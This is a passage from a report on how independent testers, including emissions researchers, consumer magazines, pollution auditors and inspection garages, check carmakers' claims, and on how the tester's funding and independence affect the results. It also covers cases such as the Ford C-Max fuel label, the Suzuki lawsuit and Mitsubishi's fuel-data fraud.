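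The temperature range makes results easier to compare, but it excludes the cold weather in which some diesels emit the most. The tests would miss a thermal window that weakened the emissions controls only below 10°C. In an official test, a range like this would also give makers a reason to design for it. That risk is smaller here because the cars were already on the road, although a maker could still change their software.

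The nonprofit Allow Independent Road-testing (AIR) used the method for its AIR Index ratings, which it launched in 2019. An A means NOx of no more than 0.08 g/km, and an E means more than 0.60. AIR rents or buys cars instead of asking the makers for them, and a fully compliant rating requires a matched pair of cars. These safeguards are better than those in the 2016 announcement, but AIR's founders include Molden, so AIR isn't a separate check on his company.

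Ford again had a poorly rated car, a 2017 Focus with a D. This time it replied that the Focus had always met EU emissions targets, according to Auto Express' *New AIR Index car emissions system launches*. Ford's claim and the rating could both be correct, because the car had only needed to pass the old laboratory test. Dan Carder, who led the West Virginia team, told the magazine that the Volkswagen scandal would probably not have happened if the index had existed 15 years earlier. He may have been too optimistic, since European authorities didn't act when the JRC reported high road emissions in 2011.

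### Measuring cars as they pass

Even two cars may not represent a model, and renting or buying cars is slow. Remote sensing avoids both problems by measuring ordinary traffic. A roadside instrument shines a beam of light through the exhaust behind each passing car, and a camera reads the number plate so that researchers can look up the model. The owner doesn't have to do anything, and the maker can't supply a specially prepared car.

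The beam captures the exhaust for only a moment and doesn't measure how much of it is coming out. It can measure how much NOx there is relative to carbon dioxide, though. Researchers can then estimate NOx per kilometre from the car's carbon dioxide emissions:

NOx per km = (NOx ÷ CO₂ in the exhaust) × CO₂ per km

If the exhaust contains 4 grams of NOx for every kilogram of carbon dioxide, and the car emits 150 g/km of carbon dioxide, its estimated NOx emissions are 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 g/km. *Can accurate distance-specific emissions of nitrogen oxide emissions from cars be determined*, by Bernard, Dornoff and Carslaw, examines whether such estimates can be accurate without measuring exhaust flow.

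A single reading is a poor guide to a car's usual emissions, because the car may have been accelerating hard or cleaning its filter at that moment. Averaging many readings removes much of this error. If single readings vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5 g/km, the uncertainty of the average of n readings is about 0.5 ÷ √n, or 0.05 g/km for 100 readings. But more readings can't correct for a bad location. If every instrument stood on an uphill road, the average would overstate emissions on flat roads, no matter how many readings were taken.

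The Real Urban Emissions Initiative (TRUE), whose partners include ICCT and the FIA Foundation, a charity, used remote sensing on a large scale. Its *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018), released in June of that year, presented ratings based on a decade of European measurements. According to DriveMag's *ICCT's study covers 4,850 vehicle models and 750,000 cars*, the data covered about 750,000 cars and 4,850 models, and the ratings used roughly half of the measurements. Bernard, Tietge and colleagues' *Explanation of the TRUE real-world passenger vehicle emissions rating system* (2018) lists the system's funders as the FIA Foundation, two other philanthropic bodies and Canada's environment ministry, with no carmaker among them.

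TRUE rates cars green if their average NOx is below 0.09 g/km over a wide range of driving conditions, yellow up to 0.18 and red above that. Every group of Euro 3, 4 and 5 diesels was rated red, as were about nine in ten of the Euro 6 diesels. The rest were yellow, according to Auto Express' *New "impossible to cheat" emissions rating system launches*.

Emissions Analytics had given an A+ to 11 Euro 6 diesel engines by October 2017, but TRUE gave none a green rating, even though its limit for green was 50% higher than the limit for an A+. Both results could be right. Emissions Analytics drove particular cars, already warm, on a standard route. TRUE averaged readings from many owners' cars, whatever their condition and the weather when they passed its instrument. A diesel could be very clean on the standard route and still emit more in cold weather or after years of use.

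The two approaches were also less separate than their results suggest. ICCT used some of the company's data, and John German of ICCT advised on the EQUA Index and helped write the explanation of TRUE's ratings. *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing* (Sjödin, Borken-Kleefeld and colleagues, 2018) compared remote sensing with PEMS and laboratory measurements for the Swiss government, using the methods to check one another.

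The sharper dispute was with the carmakers. Their European association, ACEA, called the TRUE study misleading because it left out diesels approved under the new road test, and ACEA described those cars as very clean. The criticism was fair for someone buying a new car in 2018, but it had little bearing on the older diesels that made up most of the traffic.

### Why a bad grade does not prove cheating

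TRUE's developers called their system difficult or impossible to defeat, because it has no fixed driving cycle for software to recognise. But a TRUE rating doesn't show whether a maker gamed the official test. The imaginary Alder, Birch and Cedar would all get a D from Emissions Analytics and a red from TRUE at 0.20 g/km, although only the Cedar has illegal software.

Molden told Lofthouse that Volkswagen's Euro 5 diesels, the generation at the centre of the scandal, were average for NOx in his database. Anyone using the ratings to decide which maker to investigate would have had no reason to start with Volkswagen.

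Molden was careful about this distinction when he discussed Fiat in 2017. He told The Sunday Times that when a car passes in the laboratory and performs so differently on the road, "you have to be suspicious about the technology". A good road result supports a stronger conclusion, because if a car emits little NOx on the road, any defeat device it has can't be doing much harm in those conditions.

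### Testing beyond the new official test

Cars approved under Europe's new road test emit substantially less NOx than earlier Euro 6 cars, according to the JRC. Emissions Analytics therefore began to look for high emissions in driving that the official test hardly covers. It drove eight of the new diesels at up to 110 km/h, and all stayed within the 0.168 g/km limit. When it raised the top speed to 160 km/h, their NOx increased by an average of 552%. Six still met the limit, but the other two emitted around 0.65 g/km.

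The official test allows speeds between 145 and 160 km/h for at most 3% of the motorway driving time, so carmakers have little incentive to keep NOx low at those speeds. Molden warned that even this programme's worst rating indicated a higher risk that a car broke the rules and did not show that it had.

CEN confirmed the method for older diesels in June 2023, and it was still current in July 2026. Emissions Analytics offered tests to that standard in early 2026, according to its *PEMS testing*, but much of its work now serves the industry directly. It tests designs before carmakers submit them for approval, checks cars already on sale and compares clients' vehicles with competitors'. It has also expanded into tyre and brake pollution and the air inside cars. Helping a carmaker prepare a car for approval brings the company closer to that carmaker than selling it a database does, so it matters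 more who paid for any result the company publishes.

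## Buying the car and driving it: consumer magazines and motoring clubs

Magazines and motoring clubs test cars for buyers, and their readers or members pay at least part of the cost. They mostly measure things a driver would notice, such as how much fuel a car uses and whether it stays upright in a sudden swerve. They can do this without a crash laboratory or a regulator's help, but they need a car, and how they get it affects how much readers can trust the result.

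### Bought cars and borrowed cars

Most car publications test cars that makers lend them, according to Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit magazine that has tested cars since 1936. Borrowing is cheap, but it lets the maker choose the car, and the maker could pick the best one off the line, add expensive options or prepare a car specially for the test. Mike Quincy of Consumer Reports told the Press Herald that the cars major newspapers and magazines receive often have enhancements that ordinary buyers don't get. Quincy was talking about his magazine's competitors, so he isn't a neutral source on how common this is.

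A maker has no reason to lend a car worse than the ones it sells, so a bad result from a borrowed car is stronger evidence than a good one.

Consumer Reports buys all its test cars from dealers and doesn't give its name until the day of delivery, which protects it against golden samples (cars a manufacturer has specially prepared for testing). IIHS also buys from dealers the cars it crash-tests at its own laboratory. Consumer Reports tests about 50 cars a year and recently spent more than $2 million on them in a single year. With 50 cars to cover the whole market, it can't buy many duplicates, so a fault in one car could distort a result.

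The magazine drives each car for 2,000 miles before formal testing. For the fuel test, its engineers splice a flow meter into the fuel line. They drive on a public highway at a steady 65 mph in both directions, so that wind and slope roughly cancel out. They then follow a fixed pattern of speeds, stops and idling on a test track. According to WardsAuto's *Ford Hybrid Fuel Economy Comes Under Scrutiny*, several drivers test each car, they test only in certain weather, and the magazine adjusts the results for temperature.

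Carmakers can therefore learn this test too. A Ford engineer told WardsAuto that the company had worked with Consumer Reports to understand what it looks at and which metrics it uses. But designing for this test does less harm than designing for a gentle cycle on rollers, because a car designed to save fuel at a steady 65 mph would also save fuel for many of its owners.

### A hybrid with another car's fuel economy label

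In 2012 Ford advertised two new hybrids, the C-Max wagon and the Fusion sedan, at 47 miles per gallon in town, on the highway and overall. Owners objected first, and Consumer Reports' *Owners report Ford's latest hybrids don't live up to 47-mpg claims* (2012) covered their complaints on 3 December. Later that week the magazine published its own results of 37 mpg for the C-Max and 39 for the Fusion, which The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Says Ford Overstating Some New Model MPG* (2012) reproduces. These were the largest shortfalls among the current models the magazine had tested.

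Ford's head of engineering, Raj Nair, replied that hybrids are unusually sensitive to conditions. In WardsAuto's *Ford Working With EPA on Hybrid Test Cycle*, he said that driving at 75 mph instead of 65 could lower fuel economy by 7 mpg, a temperature of 50°F instead of 70°F could lower it by 5 mpg, and a brand-new car could get 5 mpg less than one with 6,000 miles on it. Together, these effects would total 17 mpg, more than the gap. But Consumer Reports had driven at 65 mph, corrected for temperature and run the cars in for 2,000 miles, so at most part of the 5 mpg for a new car could apply.

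The magazine had a better explanation. The official highway test averages only about 48 mph and includes a good deal of gentle acceleration and coasting, so Ford's hybrids could sometimes switch off their petrol engines. On this account, the official test simply suited these cars better than driving at a steady 65 mph.

ICCT's *Complexifying the report on the Fusion and C-Max hybrids a little* criticised the magazine's method. Testing outdoors all year adds variation that a single temperature correction can't remove, since temperature affects some cars more than others. The magazine also gives highway driving slightly more weight than EPA does, which favours diesels over hybrids. And miles per gallon exaggerates differences between economical cars. In fuel used over 100 miles, the C-Max's shortfall was:

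100 ÷ 37 − 100 ÷ 47 ≈ 0.6 gallons

A car that gets 20 mpg instead of 22.5 wastes about as much fuel as the C-Max does by falling short of its label. Even measured by fuel wasted, the C-Max's gap looked larger than those of earlier hybrids. ICCT also found 23 C-Max owners who had reported their fuel economy on a government website, and they averaged 39.5 mpg. Sixteen owners of a similar Toyota, the Prius V, averaged 43 mpg, slightly better than its label.

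EPA then drove a C-Max for 4,000 miles to break it in, tested it, and measured 41 mpg. EPA's *Revised Fuel Economy Label Estimates for 2013 Ford C-Max* (2013) attributes the difference mainly to Ford's use of a Fusion test for the C-Max label. A 1977 rule let makers use one car's result for every model with the same engine, transmission and weight class, because such cars had nearly always used the same amount of fuel. The C-Max and the Fusion matched on all three, but the C-Max had a less streamlined body. In a car that used more fuel, the extra air resistance would have changed the label less, for the arithmetical reason ICCT gave.

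In August 2013 Ford relabelled the C-Max at 43 mpg, which included the gain from a software update. It had sold 32,000 of the cars, and it offered $550 to buyers and $325 to people who leased, according to Autoblog's *Ford C-Max Hybrid rerated at 43 mpg, owners offered rebates* (2013). Ford hadn't broken the labelling rule, though it had chosen not to test the C-Max separately. Consumer Reports (2013) looked for other cases and found six more pairs of cars that had identical labels but different results in its own tests. It didn't treat this as proof of anything underhanded, since more than 80% of all cars had labels derived from a formula.

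Ten months later the label figures fell again, because Ford (2014) had found a mistake in the resistance it set on the rollers. Its engineers calculated this resistance with a model and checked the model by letting a car coast on a track. When they did this with a Fusion, the resistance on the track didn't match the figure they had used on the rollers. They traced part of the problem to how they had used wind tunnel results. The table shows the combined figures in miles per gallon.

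| | C-Max Hybrid | Fusion Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 47 | 47 |
| Label after August 2013 | 43 | 47 |
| Label after June 2014 | 40 | 42 |
| Consumer Reports, December 2012 | 37 | 39 |

EPA's test in 2013 had missed this mistake, probably because the agency set its rollers with Ford's figure. The magazine didn't need the figure because it tested the cars on a road, against actual air resistance. After the second correction, the magazine's results for both cars were 3 mpg below their labels, the same as the median shortfall of the 16 other hybrids in its 2012 comparison. So the magazine had measured the size of the problem about right 18 months before Ford found all of its causes.

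It is harder to say how much the magazine contributed to the correction. It had sent its results to the agency, but EPA (2013) said it had tested the C-Max because of consumer complaints and didn't mention the magazine.

The British magazine What Car? also published fuel economy figures from road tests beside the official ones, and the German motoring club ADAC published results from laboratory tests stricter than the official test. But even a stricter laboratory test might not expose a car whose software detects that the car is on test rollers.

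### The Volkswagen diesels that beat their labels

Consumer Reports' comparison of fuel-economy labels included two Volkswagen diesels, a Golf that got 38 mpg and a Jetta wagon that got 36. Both were labeled at 34 mpg. A month earlier, Evarts (2013) had suggested in the magazine that shoppers consider diesels because they consistently beat their official estimates.

Both Volkswagen models later turned out to have the defeat device. Consumer Reports had bought such cars from ordinary dealers and driven them on real roads, which is much of what the West Virginia team did, but it had measured fuel use and not NOx emissions. The cheating may have helped the cars get good results, given the trade-off between fuel economy and NOx, but the results could also have come from the weight the magazine gives to highway driving.

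### The Mercedes that turned over

On 21 October 1997 the Swedish magazine Teknikens Värld overturned a new Mercedes A-Class in a test that simulates swerving around a child or animal in the road. The car was competing for European Car of the Year, according to CarSifu's *Cars are safer today, thanks to Mercedes-Benz's infamous elk test* (2018).

The magazine explained its method in *Baby Benz tests*, a letter to the British newspaper The Independent. It tests every car at a low speed and then faster, once with only the driver on board and once with the heaviest load the maker allows. The A-Class carried five people, with 75 kg of lead in the boot. It was already handling badly at about 50 km/h and turned over at about 60. The magazine argued that the lead made the test easier, because it sat lower than most owners' luggage would. It wrote that it had tested hundreds of cars over decades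 and no other car had performed as badly.

Other testers tried similar manoeuvres and got mixed results. Automotive News Europe's *Autos must pass many moose tests* (1997) lists them:

| Tester | Result |
|---|---|
| Vi Bilägare (September) | Ran on two wheels |
| Teknikens Värld (21 October) | Rolled over |
| Le Figaro (23 October) | Passed |
| Auto Zeitung and Stern (25 October) | Ran on two wheels |
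| TÜV, in Barcelona (26 October) | Passed |
| Auto Bild (27 October) | Rolled over |
| A test in Stavanger (28 October) | Ran on two wheels |
| Mercedes-Benz (31 October) | Passed, with electronic stability control |

The two rollovers matter despite the two passes, because testers can differ in load, tyres, speed and steering, and a car that turns over in some combinations of these is dangerous even if it stays upright in others. If Le Figaro's had been the only test that autumn, nobody would have learned of the problem. One person the trade paper interviewed argued against a single standard test for this reason, saying that testers had to try cars in many conditions. He also thought carmakers shouldn't be the ones to decide on a common test.

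Burrell reported in *Cars* on 13 November 1997 that Mercedes' parent company had halted deliveries. The company recalled the 2,500 cars it had already sold and delayed production for three months while it found a fix, according to Honest John's *Future Classic Friday* (2017).

This was not test gaming, because no official test included a swerve like this one. The Swedish magazine could find the problem because it chose its own test. A regulator can't easily do that, since it has to hold every maker to rules it has announced beforehand.

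### Auto Bild and the BMW X3

A magazine that is free to publish quickly can also suggest more than it knows. In September 2015, just after the EPA accused Volkswagen, Auto Bild reported that a BMW X3 diesel had high NOx emissions on the road. It then said it had no evidence of manipulation by BMW.

The measurement and the clarification could both have been right, because high emissions on the road don't by themselves prove cheating. But many readers that week would have taken any report of high diesel emissions as an accusation of fraud, so Auto Bild needed to state the limits of its evidence in the original report.

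### The course that Consumer Reports changed

Consumer Reports has faced a more serious accusation, that it altered a test until a car failed. In 1988 it rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV, "not acceptable" and warned that it "rolls over too easily". Suzuki sued for $60 million in 1996, after the magazine repeated the criticism in its 60th anniversary issue.

According to Suzuki's account in The Auto Channel (2002), the Samurai completed Consumer Reports' standard avoidance course 37 times without tipping, and the test drivers rated it the best of the SUVs they had tried. *Court revives Suzuki's claim against Consumer Reports* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002) describes allegations that the editorial director then told a test driver, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will," and that the car tipped after an executive who wasn't a test driver took the wheel.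 The organisation allegedly changed the course to reproduce what had happened, and some employees cheered when the Samurai tipped on the new course as well.

Testers can reasonably defend changing the course, because when a car unexpectedly tips, they should recreate the conditions to find out whether it will happen again. But a tester who keeps adjusting the course until one car fails may end up with one that almost any tall car would fail. To rule this out, the tester has to run other cars on the same course.

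By the time a similar case reached trial, Consumer Reports had shown that the shorter course didn't tip every vehicle. Its publisher, then called Consumers Union, had put 59 SUVs and 30 minivans and small trucks through the course, according to a statement in The Auto Channel (2000). Only two had tipped badly enough to be rated "not acceptable".

The other vehicle was the 1995–96 Isuzu Trooper, and Isuzu also sued. According to CBS News' *Jury Clears Consumer Reports*, the publisher maintained that two of the Trooper's wheels left the ground in 75 of 192 runs. Isuzu's lawyer argued that the testers had tipped it on purpose. After a two-month trial in 2000, the jury found that eight of the 17 statements Isuzu complained of were false, and that the magazine had shown reckless disregard for the truth in one of them. It awarded none of the $242 million Isuzu wanted.

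According to Isuzu's press release, The Auto Channel's *Jury Finds CU Made False Statements* (2000), the jurors agreed 10–0 that the testers had driven the Trooper differently from the other SUVs. If the jurors were right, the comparison with the other vehicles on the course is weaker than it looks. A driver steers each car through the cones by hand, so the test can differ between cars even when the course is the same.

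The jury awarded Isuzu nothing because American law requires a maker to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that a critic of its product knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The foreman said eight of the ten jurors had wanted to give the company as much as $25 million, but they couldn't find clear and convincing evidence that the publisher had set out to "trash the Trooper".

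Suzuki's case never reached a jury. A trial judge dismissed it, holding that the magazine's disagreement with the government over how to test for rollovers was not evidence of wrongdoing, as the publisher reported in The Auto Channel (2003). In 2002 an appeals court revived the case by two votes to one because it found that a jury could reasonably conclude the testers had wanted a predetermined result. Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Entitled to Jury Trial in Consumers Union Suit* (2003) reports that the full court then narrowly refused to reconsider. Eleven judges dissented. One of them, Alex Kozinski, wrote that lawyers would be able to pick apart any meaningful review in front of a jury, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported.

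Suzuki and the publisher of *Consumer Reports* settled in July 2004, and neither paid the other. In a joint statement, they agreed that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily", which the magazine had meant to apply to severe turns, not routine driving. They still disagreed about whether the test was valid (LACar, 2004). The publisher also promised not to mention the tests or the lawsuit in advertising or fundraising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*.

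No court decided whether Consumer Reports had rigged the Samurai test. WardsAuto reports that companies had sued the magazine a dozen times and that it had never lost a case or paid a settlement. That is a good legal record, but after the Isuzu verdict it can't be taken as evidence that the magazine was accurate.

### What it costs to defend a bad review

The Suzuki case lasted eight years, and the publisher had spent more than $5 million on it before any trial, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. That is more than Consumer Reports spends on test cars in two years, at its recent rate. The Isuzu trial also cost each side millions. A smaller magazine might have withdrawn its review long before a verdict, even if its test was sound.

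Sales of the Samurai fell sharply after the 1988 rating, and Isuzu claimed the magazine had cost it $244 million in sales and reputation. A tester with that much influence should expect companies to examine how it reached its results.

Publishing a method makes this examination easier. The original 6,500-word Samurai review described the tests and their results, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, so readers could judge the rating for themselves. But a description of the final course doesn't tell readers how the testers arrived at it, and the evidence that most damaged Consumer Reports was about what its staff said and did during that process. A tester who writes down the procedure before the first run, and records every later change and the reason for it, can answer a charge of rigging much better.

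### Readers' money and other income

If a magazine borrows cars from carmakers and sells them advertising, a carmaker that dislikes a review can threaten to stop lending cars and buying ads. Consumer Reports has avoided this dependence by taking no advertising or free samples and relying mostly on members and donors. It expected to spend more than $30 million in one year on testing and reviewing over 10,000 products and services.

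Relying on readers' money creates a different temptation, because alarming stories sell magazines. Isuzu's lawyer accused the publisher of seeking publicity to lift falling sales, and the appeals court thought a jury should hear a similar claim from Suzuki. Neither case established that the publisher had this motive.

Consumer Reports' *Commercial Service Partners* discloses that the magazine also collects a fee from the car-buying service TrueCar when a member buys a car through a TrueCar dealer. The fee gives the magazine a small reason to want members to buy cars, but no obvious reason to prefer one make.

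Licensing is riskier for Consumer Reports. For decades it banned companies from mentioning its ratings in advertising, but brands such as LG now pay to do so, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024). The licensing agent YGS lists a fee of $7,500 per model for six months' use of the "CR Recommended" mark on a manufacturer's own website and unpaid social media. YGS describes the programme, launched in June 2020, as a pilot for a few product categories and doesn't name cars among them. At that price, the magazine would have to sell 4,000 licences to cover a year of testing. But only recommended products can carry the mark, so for the first time the magazine earns more from a manufacturer when it recommends the product.

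## Does it matter who pays? Experiments, inspection records and counterexamples

Insurers save money when cars get safer, and ICCT hoped the diesels it paid West Virginia University to test would be clean. Such motives suggest which way a funder might influence a tester, but not by how much. Two larger studies, of pollution auditors in India and of garages that inspect cars in New York State, measured the effect.

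### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

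Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They chose 233 at random for the new arrangement in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the chosen plants, the researchers changed four things:

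- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- they paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- they sent engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

The last change left average pay the same. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the most accurate half got 52,500:

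0.25 × 35,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.5 × 52,500 = 45,000

### How much the auditors had been hiding

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. These plants' auditors reported that 7% of readings for dust in chimney gas were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The table shows the share of dust readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

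| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hired its own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the limit, where it passes without looking too good to be true. If the plants had really been running that close to the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

Across all the pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points:

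0.234 ÷ 0.288 ≈ 0.81

So roughly four-fifths of the false reports disappeared. Some remained, as the table shows. Auditors under the new arrangement still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The new arrangement therefore changed how firms reported, rather than only attracting more honest ones. This is a warning against judging a tester only by its reputation or its staff, because these firms' honesty depended on the terms they worked under.

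Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

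Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Plants therefore had little reason to fix small violations, even if auditors reported them honestly.

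### Payment was only one of the changes

Every plant under the new arrangement got all the changes at once. Auditors were paid from a central pool, their pay nearly doubled, plants could no longer choose their auditors, and someone began checking the readings. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, so it doesn't prove that testers shouldn't take money from the companies they test.

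Duflo and colleagues didn't have enough plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If the pool had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, auditors known to be lenient would still have got work. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to take the measurements. If pay had gone up without checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and carried on inventing figures.

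At plants under the new arrangement, the pollution that auditors reported fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just when the researchers introduced pay for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the researchers didn't randomise the bonus. There is also tentative evidence that the checks helped, since auditors hired directly by plants reported more accurately after a college had unexpectedly repeated measurements at one of the plants they audited.

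A central pool, which some people have also proposed for AI evaluators, is therefore well supported by evidence only in combination with assigned testers and repeat measurements. The experiment also lasted just two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Garages that need their customers back

New York State licenses private garages to inspect cars' emissions, and owners choose where to go. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the years studied, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the inspection fee.

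In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million inspections at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Because they couldn't observe fraud directly, they tested whether stations with more rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, passed more cars. They adjusted for each car's mileage, age, make and model, and for the area and the year.

Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. This sounds negligible, but 93% of cars passed anyway, so the increase has to come out of the 7% that failed:

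0.089 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.3%

On average, then, one more rival nearby let through about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The average station had 1.59 rivals within that distance. Over the four years, this comes to:

28,000,000 × 1.59 × 0.00089 ≈ 39,600 inspections

The first rival also seemed to matter about three times as much as this average suggests, so the total could be higher.

Areas with many inspection stations might have higher pass rates for reasons other than leniency, such as better-maintained cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at stations that organisations such as city governments and electricity companies run to inspect only their own vehicles. These stations have no customers to lose, and having more stations nearby didn't make them more lenient.

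The inspection rules provided a sharper test. The inspector reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by erasing them first. Erasing them also resets the computer's self-checks, which take a good deal of driving to complete. The inspection allowed two incomplete checks on cars up to model year 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made the trick much easier on the older ones. An extra rival raised older cars' pass rate by 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on that of newer cars. Better maintenance wouldn't explain why the effect stopped at exactly the model year when the rule changed.

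Other results fit the same explanation. New stations, which badly needed customers, responded about four times as strongly to an extra rival as established stations did. Extra rivals had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Bennett and colleagues still warn that they can't definitively call the relationship causal, because garages choose where to open. Mechanics who work close together might also learn tricks from one another. The results for fleet stations and older cars make these explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

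The study also measures only the leniency that competition adds, which is probably a small part of the total. Bennett and colleagues cite research on the older tailpipe test in California, Mexico and New York by Hubbard, Oliva, and Pierce and Snyder, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. One method was to test a cleaner car's exhaust in place of the customer's. In 2001, covert auditors in Salt Lake City caught nearly 10% of garages openly swapping cars. Pierce and Snyder also found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage, much as the audit firms in Gujarat behaved differently under different terms.

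In New York, the customer paid the same fee whether the car passed or failed. The pressure on the garage came from the customer's freedom to go elsewhere next time. Europe's carmakers had a similar freedom when they could choose which national authority approved a car and which technical service supervised its tests. By contrast, a carmaker that dislikes an IIHS rating can't hire a more lenient institute to issue a different one. When judging a tester's independence, it helps to ask whether the company under test can replace the tester, as well as who pays.

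### A research group funded by carmakers

A sponsor can also shape research without anyone in the laboratory reporting a false number. According to BioEdge, Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW fully funded the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector (EUGT, from its German initials). An opinion piece in Automotive Testing Technology International lists the parts supplier Bosch as a fourth funder. EUGT commissioned studies from outside laboratories that didn't belong to any carmaker.

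In 2014 the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque, New Mexico, ran an experiment for EUGT that exposed ten monkeys in airtight chambers to diesel exhaust. Some of the exhaust came from an old Ford pickup and some from a recent Volkswagen Beetle. The experiment was meant to show that modern diesels were clean, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German carmakers funded experiments exposing monkeys to diesel fumes* (2018).

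Volkswagen had supplied the Beetle, which had the defeat device. Customers' cars had the same software, so the Beetle wasn't a golden sample in the usual sense, but it could have misled the laboratory in the same way.

Accounts of the result differ. Fortune (2018) reported that the Volkswagen polluted more than the old Ford and that the companies decided not to publish. BioEdge describes the study as inconclusive, and Carsales calls it so pointless that no report ever came out. Whichever account is right, the public did not learn of an experiment that might have embarrassed its sponsors until journalists wrote about it in January 2018, after EUGT had closed.

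EUGT also commissioned a study at Aachen University that exposed volunteers to nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant in car exhaust. Evidence that exhaust fumes were harmless could have helped the carmakers keep European tax breaks for diesel fuel, according to Mother Jones' *German Automakers Funded Tests That Exposed Humans to Toxic Car Exhaust Pollutants* (2018). This study did appear, in 2016, and none of the volunteers reported ill effects. But an Aachen researcher told a newspaper that it revealed little, because nitrogen dioxide is only a small part of urban air pollution. The measurements may have been honest, but a sponsor can still benefit from a narrow question if readers take the answer to be about diesel exhaust in general.

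These press accounts cover two studies, so they can't show whether EUGT's other work had the same problems. The West Virginia study's sponsor also hoped to find that diesels were clean, but the researchers found their own cars and made the unwelcome results public. In Albuquerque, a member of the sponsoring group supplied the car, and the results were never published. Control over the sample and publication seems to have mattered more than what the sponsor hoped to find.

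### Nissan checks Mitsubishi's figures

So far, this report has described only outside testers who succeeded. A fairer judgment of how much a system can rely on such people would include frauds that someone else exposed.

In April 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had manipulated data to overstate the fuel economy of 625,000 Japanese minicars, according to Fortune (2016). There were four models, two of which Mitsubishi made for Nissan. Mitsubishi Motors' *Regarding the Report to MLIT Concerning Improper Conduct in Fuel Consumption Testing* explains that the company had manipulated running resistance, the roller setting that Ford got wrong by mistake with its hybrids. If this setting is too low, the car uses less fuel in the laboratory than it should.

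Nissan found the problem while developing the next generation of minicars. It measured the fuel consumption of the existing ones for reference, and its results didn't match the official figures, according to a Mitsubishi statement quoted by Carsales. Nissan then asked Mitsubishi to review the running resistance, and Mitsubishi's internal investigation uncovered the manipulation.

A magazine could probably have made the same measurement, as Consumer Reports did when it drove Ford's hybrids on a highway. But Nissan knew which input to question, and it was a business partner that Mitsubishi couldn't easily ignore. It also had a direct interest in the answer because it sold the cars under its own name.

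Mitsubishi soon also admitted that it had been using test methods that broke Japanese rules for 25 years (Fortune, *Mitsubishi Just Admitted It Used Dodgy Mileage Data for 25 years*, 2016). An improper method doesn't always produce a badly wrong figure, so some models may not have had a gap large enough for outsiders to notice. In August, after its own investigation found overstated fuel economy, the transport ministry ordered the company to stop selling eight more models (Toh, *Mitsubishi Motors Apologizes Over Fuel Economy Test Misconduct*, 2016).

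In 2018 Nissan reported to the same ministry that it had run improper fuel economy and emissions tests in its own final inspections, so it was not an especially virtuous watchdog.

### Daihatsu's own committee

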